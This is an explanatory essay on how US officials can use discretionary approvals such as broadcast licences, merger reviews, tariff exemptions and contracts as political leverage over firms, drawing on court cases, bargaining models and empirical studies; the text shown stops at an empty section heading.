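# Government licensing power used as political leverage over private firms

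## How a government approval becomes a source of leverage

Governments decide whether firms may broadcast, merge, export certain goods or sell to the state. Agencies hold these powers for public reasons, such as keeping markets competitive or keeping military technology from an enemy. But when a firm badly needs a permission, officeholders can trade it for things they have no legal power to order, or withhold it because the firm has annoyed them. Complaints about this in the United States go back at least two decades and concern both parties. They multiplied after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, and his administration describes many of the disputed actions as ordinary law enforcement.

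Four kinds of US government approval recur in these disputes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants and renews the licences that radio and television stations need, and approves their transfer. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission reviews large mergers on antitrust grounds, and the FCC conducts a separate review if broadcast licences change hands. The Commerce Department decides whether companies may export sensitive goods such as advanced computer chips. The Pentagon and other agencies choose their suppliers, and can exclude a company by labelling it a security risk.

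Artificial intelligence may add a fifth, the training veto, which would let a government forbid or halt a training run by law or by controlling the hardware. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it lasts weeks or months on many chips.

### Permits with and without discretion

Many permits give officials nothing to bargain with. *Approvals, decisions, and appeals*, a guide from the Californian city of Walnut Creek, lists new roofs, skylights and replacement water heaters among the jobs that staff approve "over the counter", usually on the day they review the plans. Staff issue the permit if the plans meet the standards, which lawyers call a ministerial decision. An official who refuses anyway is in a weak position, because the applicant can ask a court to order the approval, as CEQA Developments' *Supreme Court Holds Stanislaus County Well Permit Decisions Under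 State Standards* (2020) explains.

A discretionary approval is a permission that a firm needs from government and that officials grant or withhold under a standard loose enough to justify either decision. Whether an approval is discretionary depends on how the rule is written and has little to do with how controversial the business is. Many officials would like to see adult bookstores gone, but the ordinance that licenses them in Littleton, Colorado, lists eight specific grounds for refusal and gives the city about 40 days to decide, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. Lakewood, Ohio, once had a much looser rule for newspaper vending boxes, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988). Publishers needed a new permit every year, and the mayor could refuse it for any reason he chose to state or attach any terms he thought "necessary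 and reasonable".

Federal broadcasting law is closer to Lakewood than to Littleton. When a station's licence passes to a new owner, the FCC decides whether the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the order that approved the transfer of control of CBS's parent company, describes the procedure. The commissioners check that the deal breaks no statute or rule, look for harms to the public, and then weigh benefits, which the applicants must prove. They may also impose conditions or accept "voluntary commitments". *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) recounts that Congress never defined the public interest and that the FCC has consistently rejected calls for concrete standards. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the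 agency under President Obama, called the public interest "a pretty malleable concept" in an interview days before he left.

### From application to concession

A hypothetical company that owns television stations wants to buy a rival. It has lined up lenders and agreed to a closing deadline, but it needs approval from a government agency that applies a vague standard. While the application is pending, one of the company's stations runs a report that embarrasses a senior official, who then says in an interview that some broadcasters have forgotten their duty to the public. Nobody mentions the merger, but the review stalls, or the agency opens an inquiry into an old complaint against the station.

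The company's lawyers can infer the connection, and may advise waiting or suing. The company can also offer a concession, such as money, a change of policy or gentler news coverage. If it does and the agency approves the application, the agency publishes an order finding that the deal will benefit viewers; if the company refuses and the agency rejects the application, the agency finds that the deal would harm them. Either finding might be sincere, or it might be a pretext, a lawful reason that an official gives for an act with a different purpose. The vaguer the legal standard, the easier it is to write a pretext.

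Pollack (2026), in *Governance by Shakedown*, finds nearly the same sequence across the second Trump administration's dealings with universities, law firms, broadcasters and foreign governments. Officials cite a legal or policy ground, which need not be false, use it to invoke a discretionary power against a particular target, and then offer relief in return for concessions. In Pollack's view, these episodes differ from normal enforcement because the harm comes before any finding of a violation, officials pick targets for their enmity, vulnerability or value as examples, and the demands have little to do with the alleged offence. These are differences of degree, so Pollack and officials will sometimes disagree about whether a case is a shakedown or a settlement.

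The more an approval is worth to a firm, the more leverage officials have. Applicants for land-use permits are "especially vulnerable" to coercion because the permit is often worth far more than what the government wants in exchange, Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2013 opinion quoted in The Land Report's *Supreme Court Sides With Landowners*. A company that stands to lose a billion-dollar merger will not fight hard over a few million dollars or one programme. This leverage lets regulators obtain concessions "quickly and cheaply" that they might not get otherwise, according to a 2018 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

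Firms must also think about their next application. In *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, Parrillo (2025) searched court dockets for suits that industries had brought against their federal health-and-safety regulators, mainly between 2013 and 2021. Companies seldom sued when they expected the same agency to keep making decisions about them indefinitely and their commercial interests also broadly matched its mission, as when a drugmaker profits from the public's trust in drug safety. Parrillo does not study political pressure, and most of this restraint is probably harmless. But a firm that depends on a regulator's goodwill has a reason to give in quietly, whatever the regulator's motive.

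### Punishing, extracting and deterring

Officeholders can use this leverage to punish, extract concessions, or deter. Punishment is for something the firm has already done, and nothing the firm offers will end it. Extraction is pressure that stops when the firm supplies what the official wants. Deterrence works on other firms that are watching. An official who stalls a merger can do all three at once, punishing a broadcaster for last year's reporting, extracting a promise about next year's, and deterring other broadcasters with pending applications.

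Trump's executive orders against law firms in early 2025 show how deterrence can reach firms that no order names. The orders named five firms, of which four sued and won in the district courts and one settled. Eight more major firms then made agreements with the administration although no order had named them, and Pollack puts the settlements' total at nearly a billion dollars in promised legal work. Officials sometimes address the rest of an industry directly. Brookings' *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile* quotes a public notice of May 2026 in which the FCC told broadcasters in general that it "will not hesitate to exercise its statutory authority" to make them meet their public-interest obligations or to give the licence to someone who would. Brookings reads the notice as a warning, though it can also be read neutrally as a reminder of the law.

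Deterrence can work before an official has done anything. During the 2004 presidential campaign, a large shareholder in the broadcaster Sinclair said, "Those guys at Sinclair better watch out if Kerry is elected". *FCC First Amendment Risks* (Skorup and Koopman, 2016) quotes the remark in a footnote. John Kerry had no power over licences at the time, but the shareholder assumed he would if he became president.

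These uses leave different amounts of evidence. A firm that officials have punished has little left to lose, so it may well go to court and bring the facts out. A firm that has conceded has a signed deal and its approval, so it has good reason to call the arrangement voluntary. Deterrence leaves almost no evidence, because nobody can count the reports that editors chose not to run.

### Delay and the missing evidence

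Refusing an application takes an agency a lot of work. If the FCC thinks a licence transfer fails the public-interest test, it cannot simply turn it down and must send the application to a hearing. Delay requires no findings, and it may have the same effect as a refusal on a company waiting to close a deal, as financing lapses, staff leave and the other side loses patience. A court may eventually rule for the applicant, but the company still lacks approval in the meantime, and relief may arrive "too little and too late", as the U.S. Supreme Court said of newspapers in *Lakewood*. Pollack thinks legally weak threats succeed so often because officials can inflict harm at once, while courts take months or years to undo it.

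Deadlines help only if they cover every step. Under a licensing ordinance in Dallas, the police chief had 30 days to approve a sexually oriented business, but other city departments had to inspect the premises first, and the inspections had no deadline. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices on this point, called the absence of a time limit "a species of unbridled discretion". Federal agencies still have wide control over when they act. In 2026, appeals judges asked when the FCC's commissioners would hold a vote, sought by a merger's opponents, on the deal their staff had approved in March. The agency's lawyer answered that it expected to act "this year" and that courts do not normally set an agency's timetable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Says It Will Vote on Media Bureau Approval of Nexstar-TEGNA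 Merger*.

Jawboning is lawyers' term for informal official pressure on a private firm, backed by an open or implied threat of government action. When the threat is only implied, the firm may have no letter or order to show a judge. If it changes its behaviour, the change looks like its own decision, and in a sense is. The justices in the Lakewood case imagined a newspaper that endorses the mayor, or stops criticising him, in the hope of a speedy permit. They noted that with annual renewals, linking a later refusal to what a paper printed "might well prove impossible".

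Because the evidence is so thin, outsiders should also be careful about accusing officials. Applications can stall for mundane reasons, and complicated mergers take a long time under every administration. An official may also criticise a company's conduct without considering its pending application. A single critical remark followed by a delay is suspicious but proves little. The suspicion is stronger when this happens repeatedly to an administration's critics and never to its friends.

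### Why the discretion exists

Congress had a reason to give the FCC a vague standard for broadcast licenses rather than a checklist. There were fewer radio frequencies than people who wanted them, so someone had to choose among applicants. In the 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, the networks argued that the FCC should act only like a traffic officer, keeping stations from interfering with each other. The justices asked how such an officer could choose between two applicants for one frequency when both had the money and the technical skill. Congress could not make those choices itself, and radio was changing too fast for it to list every future problem. The Court added that the FCC's discretion had limits.

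Merger review needs judgment because it rests on predictions about prices and rivals that no statute can settle in advance. Export control has further difficulties, since a hostile buyer can use a precise public rule to work out how to get round it, and the technology may change before legislators can amend the list. Clarence Dill, the senator in charge of the 1927 radio bill, defended the new commission's broad authority by saying that "Power must be lodged somewhere". He feared a commission servile to great corporations, which is nearly the opposite of what broadcasters complain about today.

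### Telling ordinary conditions from political leverage

Officials with discretion will bargain, and much of the bargaining is useful. If a merger would give one company two of the three stations in a town, the agency can approve it on condition that the company sells one. Such a deal can be legitimate even though the two sides have unequal power. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein points out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Governance by Consent in Health Policy?* (2026) that contract law lets the stronger party drive a hard bargain. Courts may still decline to enforce the deal against the weaker party if an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative, or if serious flaws in the bargaining were combined with unusually one-sided terms. A Cato Institute article on FCC merger reviews treats every condition the agency obtains this way as coerced, because a company that offers nothing will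 have its deal rejected. That seems too broad, since it would also condemn the sale of the extra station. Three tests better distinguish ordinary conditions from political leverage.

One test is whether the condition relates to the purpose of the approval. For land-use permits, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) requires a "nexus" and "rough proportionality" between what the government demands and the effects of the project. In a merger, selling a station addresses a concern about local monopoly, while a payment to a cause the president favours addresses no concern about the merger. The test weakens as the purpose gets vaguer, because an agency charged with the whole public interest can claim that nearly anything is related to it. Skorup and Koopman complained in 2016, well before the current disputes, that the FCC was drawing "nominally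 voluntary concessions" on programming, hiring and internet policy out of merging firms.

Another test is whether the condition is public. Epstein proposes that the government disclose what the firm promised, what it got in return, whether either side could have walked away, and what would have happened if the firm had refused. An undisclosed term in a routine approval needs explaining, but secrecy is sometimes justified, for instance when the terms would reveal a military weakness. Haste can also be justified. The law professor David Pozen, a sharp critic of policy made through one-off deals, concedes in Balkinization's *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025) that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 arguably warranted such deals.

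The last test is whether the condition depends on the firm's speech or loyalty. One way to check is to ask whether officials would have demanded the same of a company with the same market share and the opposite politics. A condition that depends on speech or loyalty is the hardest to excuse, but broadcasting produces awkward cases because the FCC has long counted viewpoint diversity as part of the public interest. In its Paramount order, the FCC listed the buyer's commitment to "viewpoint diversity, and fair, unbiased, and fact-based reporting" among the deal's benefits. The commitment was public and relevant to the FCC's mission as the agency describes it, but it was also a promise to a government agency about the news.

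## Why firms give in, and how far politics sways approvals

A firm that faces a demand from an official has two costs to compare. Conceding costs it whatever the official wants, in money, policy or reputation. Refusing exposes its application to whatever the official can do. In a simple model, the firm concedes if

*C* < *d* × *t* + *q* × *V* + *k*

where *C* is the cost of the concession. On the right, *d* is the firm's loss for each month of delay, and *t* is the number of extra months before it gets the approval or a court steps in. The added chance of a final denial is *q*, the value of the approval is *V*, and *k* is the cost of the legal fight. All of these are the firm's own guesses, so it may concede to an official who would never have carried out the threat, or who did not mean to make one.

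Merging companies bear such costs even when politics plays no part. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Costs of M&A Antitrust Review and Acquirer Lobbying* (2018) lists filing fees, legal expenses and the breakup fees owed when a deal fails. Delay also costs them money, and an AI developer held up in the middle of a training run would have to pay for idle chips.

In July 2025 Paramount, the parent company of CBS, agreed to pay $16 million to settle a private lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview. The FCC was still reviewing an $8 billion deal that would give Paramount new owners, and the company said the two matters were unrelated. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the firm stood to gain 10% of the deal's price, or $800 million. The settlement was 2% of that gain, so if refusing to settle raised the risk of denial by two percentage points, the expected loss would equal the settlement, not counting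 delay or legal fees.

Delay alone could have the same effect. If the owners could earn 10% a year on the $800 million, each month of waiting would cost them about $6.7 million. The table repeats both calculations for other assumed gains.

| Assumed gain, as a share of the $8 billion price | Gain | Added risk of denial worth $16 million | Delay worth $16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $160 million | 10 points | 12 months |
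| 5% | $400 million | 4 points | about 5 months |
| 10% | $800 million | 2 points | about 10 weeks |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | 1 point | about 5 weeks |

This arithmetic doesn't show why Paramount paid. Companies often settle weak lawsuits to be rid of them and save legal fees, even when no regulator is involved. But unless the expected gain was small, even a slight fear of the FCC would have made paying the cheaper choice.

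Money is also the easiest part of *C* to count. A news company that softens its coverage may lose reporters and its audience's trust, which could hurt it more than any payment. But an official may instead demand something that management already wanted to do, such as dropping an unpopular internal policy. *C* is then close to zero, and the official can still announce a victory.

### Repeated demands and lone resisters

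A firm that pays once may face another demand. If each payment of *C* leads to another demand of the same size with probability *r*, the expected total is *C* + *rC* + *r*²*C* + …, or *C* / (1 − *r*). With an even chance of a repeat, a $16 million concession has an expected cost of $32 million. With a 90% chance, the expected cost is $160 million, and a firm with $800 million at stake should refuse unless it thinks refusal adds at least 20 percentage points to the risk of denial. The official can hardly make a binding promise to stop, since a written promise would be evidence of the threat.

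This seems to give firms with many applications ahead of them the most reason to resist, but they also have the most to lose, because a resentful agency can delay their future applications as well as the current one. Parrillo found that companies seldom sue a regulator they expect to deal with indefinitely, which suggests that this risk often outweighs the reason to resist.

Conceding can also offend the next officeholders. A contributor to The Government Contractor (2026), a legal periodical, warns companies working on the Trump administration's main projects that a Democratic White House could use the procurement system against them from 2029. That risk is real but years away, and the executives who conceded may have left by then.

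Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A board that refused to pay $16 million and then lost $800 million would have much to explain to shareholders, and the company's accounts would not show any benefit to press freedom or to other companies. The duty does not force a board to give in, because American courts usually leave such business judgments to directors, and no board may lawfully approve a bribe. Still, settling is easier to justify than resisting, which directors must defend as serving the company's long-term value.

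The official has much less to lose. Suppose a concession is worth *G* to the official, the firm gives in with probability *p*, and *e* is the effort and bad publicity the official faces from punishing a firm that refuses. The threat is worth making if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *e*. If *e* is a tenth of *G*, that holds whenever *p* is above about 9%. The official faces *e* only if the firm refuses, and punishing by delay makes *e* smaller still.

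Firms would often do better to resist together. Suppose ten companies each face a $16 million demand, and one of them could end the practice with a lawsuit that would cost it $40 million. The lawsuit would save the group $160 million, but each company would rather pay its $16 million, or better still wait for another to sue, so possibly nobody does. A trade association can spread the legal fees by suing for all its members, but the delay still falls on whichever company has an application pending. Each settlement also makes the remaining holdouts more conspicuous. The eight law firms that made agreements with the Trump administration before any order named them may have reasoned this way, even as four others were winning in court.

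### Rent extraction and political bargaining

Economists had a theory of such threats long before the recent disputes. *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, a review of a book by the law-and-economics scholar Fred McChesney, starts from an older belief that governments regulate industries to correct market failures such as natural monopoly. George Stigler and other Chicago economists replaced this with a more cynical account, in which an industry seeks regulation because it keeps competitors out. The extra profits are "rents", returns above what the owners need to stay in business. Politicians create these rents in exchange for support. Sidak points out in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* that consumers pay for this because protection raises the industry's prices.

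In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, McChesney set out to supplement the older theory with the opposite transaction, in which a politician can threaten to take away profits that a firm already earns and accept payment for leaving them alone. The firm will pay up to the amount it expects to lose. No law or regulation changes, so outsiders see nothing happen. According to a review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, McChesney's main complaint about the earlier models was that they treated politicians as passive brokers between interest groups, when people with that much power would surely act more aggressively.

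The theory assumes that officials care about votes, money and praise, and that the firm owns something valuable that it cannot easily move out of reach. It also assumes that the threat is believable, and that the official can call it off and keep it off for long enough to make giving in worthwhile. That last condition is often hard to meet in a legislature, where no single member can guarantee that a bill will fail. It is much easier to meet for an agency head who decides one company's application.

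Whether a stalled approval counts as extraction depends on what the firm had a right to expect. An official who withholds an approval the firm is legally entitled to is threatening to take something away, but if the law leaves the decision open, the official may be selling a favour. Threats are very hard to separate from favours in broadcasting, because the FCC's public-interest standard requires applicants to prove that a licence transfer brings benefits.

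*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) models bargaining between a politician and a firm's manager to explain how state-owned companies behave and how privatisation affects them. The politician wants the firm to employ more people than it needs, because jobs bring votes, while the manager wants profits. The politician can offer subsidies from the treasury, and the manager can offer bribes. They settle on the combination that is best for them jointly, and taxpayers, who have no part in the bargaining, pay for it.

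In the model, if the two sides can pay each other freely, the number of jobs is the same whichever side has the legal right to set it, because the other can buy the decision. If bribery is impossible, the number depends heavily on who holds that right. For approvals, this means a ban on bribes gives limited protection if officials can legally accept concessions that serve the same purpose, such as a settlement or a change in coverage. The model leaves out courts, a hostile press and firms with principles, and it assumes that both sides keep their word.

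Some evidence from poorer countries fits the idea that firms and governments trade favors. Desai and Olofsgård (2011), in *The Costs of Political Influence*, used World Bank surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries. Firms that considered themselves influential faced lower regulatory barriers and got credit more easily, but they also employed more workers than they needed and paid more tax. The answers are self-reported, and a large employer might become influential because it is large, so the surveys cannot establish whether influence or size came first.

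### Politicians and merger reviews

Two antitrust agencies, not Congress, review mergers, but the House and Senate judiciary committees oversee these agencies and can call their leaders to hearings and press for changes to their budgets. In *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017) tested whether merging companies did better if their own senator or representative sat on one of these committees. For 1,013 mergers between listed US companies from 1998 to 2010, they matched each company's headquarters to its politicians and measured the strength of the link by the politicians' years on the committee.

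The link mattered only in the 547 mergers likely to worry antitrust officials because the companies competed or one supplied the other's industry. In that group, an increase of one standard deviation in the buyer's committee seniority raised the probability of "early termination", the quickest form of clearance, by 12.1%. It also shortened the review by 5.8 days, against an average of 139 days for all the mergers. At the $6.7 million a month from the Paramount illustration, 5.8 days would be worth about $1.3 million.

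A senior politician on the target company's side lengthened the review by 13 days if the target was fighting a hostile takeover, and shortened it by 13 days if the target wanted the deal. This suggests that the agencies followed the local company's wishes. Politicians worried mainly about local job losses would have resisted friendly takeovers too.

Companies with powerful representatives may differ from others in ways that also affect their mergers. Mehta and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when politicians left the committees. They judged 25 of the 54 departures to be unrelated to conditions in the member's home area, because the member had moved to another committee, died or fallen ill. After these departures, reviews became slower and less favourable for buyers in the member's area, compared with similar mergers elsewhere. The change was detectable only when senior members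 left. Representation on ten other powerful committees in each chamber made no difference. The journal version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), keeps the main conclusion.

This is careful work, but it measures modest outcomes. The agencies tried to block only six of the 1,013 mergers and attached conditions to 48, so nearly all the variation is between quick clearance and ordinary clearance. The data exclude deals that companies abandoned before the review ended, and companies may have dropped some of those after a private warning from regulators. The effect on outcomes is only weakly significant for all the departures together. The period also ends in 2010, and the politicians are legislators, who have much less control over an antitrust agency than a president does.

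### Exemptions from the 2018 tariffs

The best data on discretionary approvals come from trade. In 2018 and 2019 the first Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China, and importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. The office denied 87% of the nearly 53,000 requests it received, mostly for failing to show severe economic harm. Officials told the GAO, Congress's audit agency, that no single factor was essential to a decision. The GAO also criticised the office for not fully documenting its procedures. Researchers can therefore study tens of thousands of similar applications that were judged under a loose standard, each with a recorded decision.

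Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 of these requests to the listed companies that made them. The office approved 14.6%. To rule out donations made to win exemptions, the researchers used contributions from the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, and measured them relative to company size. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, and the same increase in lobbying raised it by 2.15 points.

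The sums are tiny for a large company. BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024) reports that $35,000 to Republican candidates raised the odds of approval from roughly one in seven to one in five, and that as little as $4,000 to Democrats lowered them. An approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals out of 1,022. This understates the distortion because it subtracts the approvals that donors to Democrats lost from those that other companies gained.

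A company that lobbies might do well because it explains its case better. The result for donations to Democrats is harder to explain this way, since giving money to the other party should not make an application less informative. Those donors may have differed from other companies in other ways, so Fotak and colleagues checked whether Republican-leaning states, particular industries, exposure to political risk or the number of jobs could account for the pattern. The donation results held, but the lobbying result lost statistical significance in several tests. Companies that gave to Trump's inauguration had no higher approval rate, which does not fit well with the idea that the president's circle was rewarding its donors.

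One of the paper's control variables is puzzling. Products that China had singled out for its industrial strategy were supposed to have a poor chance of exemption, and the paper includes a remark that the office "virtually never" approved them. Yet in its table of averages, such products make up 62% of the approved requests and only 35% of the rejected ones. The donation results barely change without this variable, so the inconsistency probably does not undermine them. It does cast doubt on the paper's claim that this criterion mattered most in the decisions.

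The same authors also examined a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran with public comments and oversight by an inspector general. Political spending had no relation to approvals there. The authors attribute this to better oversight. They may be right, but Commerce approved almost 89% of the requests in their sample, so firms had much less to compete for. In a Cato Institute brief, they acknowledge that their findings cover a single administration.

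Other researchers read the China exemptions more charitably. Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li studied all the requests. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie, 2025) reports their finding that lobbying, a hired representative and a supportive comment letter were each associated with a 3.4% to 9.1% higher likelihood of approval. The office also spent longer on such requests and was less likely to reject them for missing information, which suggests that lobbying worked at least partly by getting officials to read the file. *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025) likewise models lobbying as a way for companies to tell officials what an exemption would achieve. *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade* (Swenson, 2025) uses detailed trade data and concludes that approvals were consistent with the official criteria on alternative suppliers.

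These findings do not exclude favouritism, because an agency can apply its criteria in most cases and still let politics decide some of the close ones. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg found in *Section 301 and politics* that companies were 10% more likely to be approved if their county's Republican vote share was ten points higher. Geography is a cruder measure than donations, because Republican counties have different industries, but it also suggests that politics influences approvals.

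The power to grant exemptions may also have made the general rule harsher. In a simulation by Chor, Grant and Li, a government that can grant exemptions sets an average tariff of 21.5% instead of 20.7%, and the loss to the economy rises from $11.9 billion to $14.4 billion. McChesney would have expected something similar, since a heavier burden makes relief more valuable. The government in the simulation has a more innocent reason, since it uses exemption requests to find out which tariffs do more harm than good. In Yan's model, however, lobbying moderates the tariff.

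Evidence from Trump's second term is thinner. Aspan (2026), in *Trump grants tariff breaks to ‘politically connected’ companies, Senate Democrats say*, reports that two senior Democrats accused the president of giving tariff relief to companies whose chief executives had courted him. Apple's chief executive, for example, had personally courted Trump, and its products escaped the worst of the tariffs. But the accusation comes from political opponents, and a few famous companies can't stand in for a full list of those that did and didn't get relief.

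Gallemore, Hoopes and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing to Politicians*, studied listed companies' earnings calls from November 2016 to August 2025. They had a language model score how far each discussion of tariffs under Trump seemed designed to please the politicians behind them. Companies with more exposure to tariffs scored higher, as did those that lobbied or donated. In Trump's first term, companies with higher scores won more tariff exemptions, even after accounting for donations and lobbying, but they did not win more government contracts. Gallemore and colleagues do not claim that flattery caused the approvals, and they concede that even human readers might disagree about which remarks are tailored to politicians.

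### Contracts and state advertising

Governments can also favour a supplier after awarding a contract, when fewer people are paying attention. In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021) studied federal contracts around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians, which end a company's political connection at a time it did not choose. Connected companies bid low to win contracts and later renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their favour. The pattern held across industries and types of contract, and it increased the companies' value.

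*Political Influence and Government Investment* (2016), an earlier version by the same three economists, used a different design. It focused on campaign contributions in close elections, where chance largely decides whether a company's candidate wins. Companies with influence won more and larger contracts, and faced weaker competition and looser oversight. Because the two designs agree, the result is less likely to be a coincidence. Neither is perfect, since a politician may resign suddenly because of a scandal that also involves the company, and some renegotiations reflect real changes in the work. Both designs also detect favours, so they provide little evidence about companies that lost a contract because they had annoyed someone.

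The closest thing to a measurement of pressure on the press comes from Hungary. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) compared government advertising in news outlets with their coverage of corruption. Politically connected outlets received far more state advertising and reported less on scandals that hurt the government. Readership could not easily explain the difference in advertising, which shifted sharply when outlets changed owners.

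In a 2017 version of the paper, Szeidl and Szucs describe a first phase, in which a single investor with ties to the government controlled the favoured media. The collapse of that relationship served as a natural test, and the favours stopped in both directions. An owner who had supported the government purely from conviction might have lost the advertising, but would have had less reason to change the coverage. Conviction could also have changed, and the published version uses a further model to separate the owners' ideology from the exchange of favours. The study covers one country, where the state is a big advertiser, and advertising money is easier to redirect than a broadcast licence. It adds to the American work by measuring the concession itself, in the form of coverage that readers did not get.

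Only rough tallies exist so far for US contracts in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, listed about 7,200 terminated contracts. NOTUS's *DOGE’s Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* calculated that only about 12% of those based in the United States were for work in Republican districts. That figure does not by itself show political targeting, because about half of all the terminations came from closing the US Agency for International Development, whose contractors cluster around heavily Democratic Washington. A fair test would compare the cuts with where the contracts were originally.

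### Threats that never reach the data

All these studies compare recorded decisions, but when a firm gives in to a threat, the recorded decision may look ordinary. Suppose 100 firms apply for a permit and officials secretly threaten ten of them. Nine concede and get their permits. The tenth refuses, and the agency rejects its application for a plausible technical reason. A researcher would see 99 approvals and one rejection, with no sign that nine of the approved firms had made concessions. If all ten had conceded, every application would have been approved, leaving no differences to study. A weak statistical link between politics and approvals could therefore mean either that officials are fair or that firms have learned to give in early.

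Firms that expect bad treatment may also never apply. A broadcaster that drops a merger plan because the president dislikes its news programmes does not appear in lists of mergers, and a company that stops donating to the opposition afterwards looks like one that never cared about politics. Both would tend to make the measured effects smaller than the real ones. The measured effects could also be too large, because well-connected companies often have better lawyers and stronger applications, and researchers can only partly control for this.

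Public pressure on a company can fall outside any dataset of approvals because no application is involved. In April 2025, after reports that Amazon might show customers how much the tariffs were adding to prices, the White House accused the company of a hostile political act. Amazon quickly abandoned the idea and Trump praised its founder, as Gallemore and colleagues recount. They add that presidents of both parties have attacked companies by name, from drugmakers under Bill Clinton to retailers under Joe Biden.

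Averages are also a poor guide to any particular case. Donations moved the odds of a tariff exemption by about four points, but that figure doesn't show whether officials treated a given company unfairly, and a president may ignore thousands of routine applications while taking a close interest in one broadcaster. Documents are better evidence about individual decisions. Democracy Docket's *Energy Department admits canceling federal clean energy grants in blue states* describes a court document on the cancellation of more than $7.5 billion in grants, in which department officials stated that the decisions were "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". Democracy Docket, founded by the Democratic lawyer Marc Elias, is partisan, but the quoted words are the department's own. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had told a House committee that grant decisions should not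 depend on how a state votes "and they weren't". The document became public through a lawsuit by a group of California scientists who had lost research grants.

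## Broadcast licences

In April 2026 the FCC told the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal years before their licences ran out. In November a federal judge blocked the review, finding that it was probably retaliation for ABC's programmes. The FCC says it was investigating discrimination at ABC's parent company, Disney.

### How a station gets and keeps its licence

The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks. ABC needs no licence to supply programmes to stations across the country, most of which belong to other companies. But it does need licences for the eight stations it owns, which serve six of the ten largest US markets and contribute significantly to its profits, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). An official who dislikes a network programme can threaten those licences.

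A company that wants to build a new station applies for a construction permit when the FCC offers a channel. It must meet rules on foreign ownership, character and engineering, and if several companies want the same commercial channel, the FCC auctions it. The winner builds the station and receives a licence for up to eight years. Most owners today instead buy an existing station, which requires the FCC's consent.

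Licences expire state by state, so all of California's television stations come up for renewal together. A station's owner applies about four months before expiry. Opponents then have roughly three months to file a "petition to deny", which must allege specific facts and include a sworn statement. Anyone may also send an informal objection.

The FCC used to accept petitions against a licence only from people with an economic or technical stake, mostly rival broadcasters. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that representatives of the audience could object too. The case concerned WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, which Black viewers and their allies accused of keeping the civil rights movement off the air. The FCC renewed the station's licence anyway, and in 1969 the court overturned the renewal. Viewers can have good reasons to complain about what a station broadcasts, and Carr's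 argument that broadcasters have a duty to their whole community has a respectable history.

If an application raises a serious factual dispute, or the FCC cannot find that the station meets the renewal standard, the agency issues a hearing designation order. The order lists the questions to settle and starts a proceeding much like a trial. Either an administrative law judge or the commissioners can preside, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains, and the owner can appeal a refusal to the federal courts. The station normally has to prove that it deserves renewal, but the FCC would have the burden of proof if it tried to revoke a licence mid-term.

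A hearing order can do a station a lot of damage even though it does not take the station off the air. Hearings may last for years, and the FCC generally will not let an owner sell a station while the owner's fitness is in question. Lenders and advertisers can also read the order, which may make them less willing to do business with the station.

### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

Until 1996 a station's owner could also lose its channel to a competitor. Anyone could apply for the channel when the licence ran out, and the FCC would compare the challenger with the existing owner. The existing owner nearly always won, but in January 1969 the FCC took a Boston channel from the publisher of the *Herald Traveler* newspaper and awarded it to a rival group. The decision encouraged challengers elsewhere.

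President Richard Nixon saw how he might use licence challenges against the *Washington Post*. On 15 September 1972, three months into the paper's reporting on the Watergate burglary, the White House taping system recorded him discussing the paper with two aides. He predicted "damnable, damnable problems" for the *Post*, which owned television stations and would have to renew their licences. John Dean, the White House counsel, remarked that more outsiders were applying for licences that others held. Nixon replied that there would be plenty of such applications for the *Post*'s licences.

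By early January 1973, four groups had applied to take over the Washington Post Company's two Florida stations, three for WJXT in Jacksonville and one for WPLG in Miami. Several of the applicants had ties to Nixon, including a fundraiser for his Florida campaign. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoirs that the company spent over a million dollars on lawyers and that its shares lost more than half their value, though the whole stock market was falling at the time. The company kept both licences. Investigators never proved that the White House had arranged the challenges, and the channels were valuable enough to attract applicants without its encouragement.

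### The 1996 renewal standard

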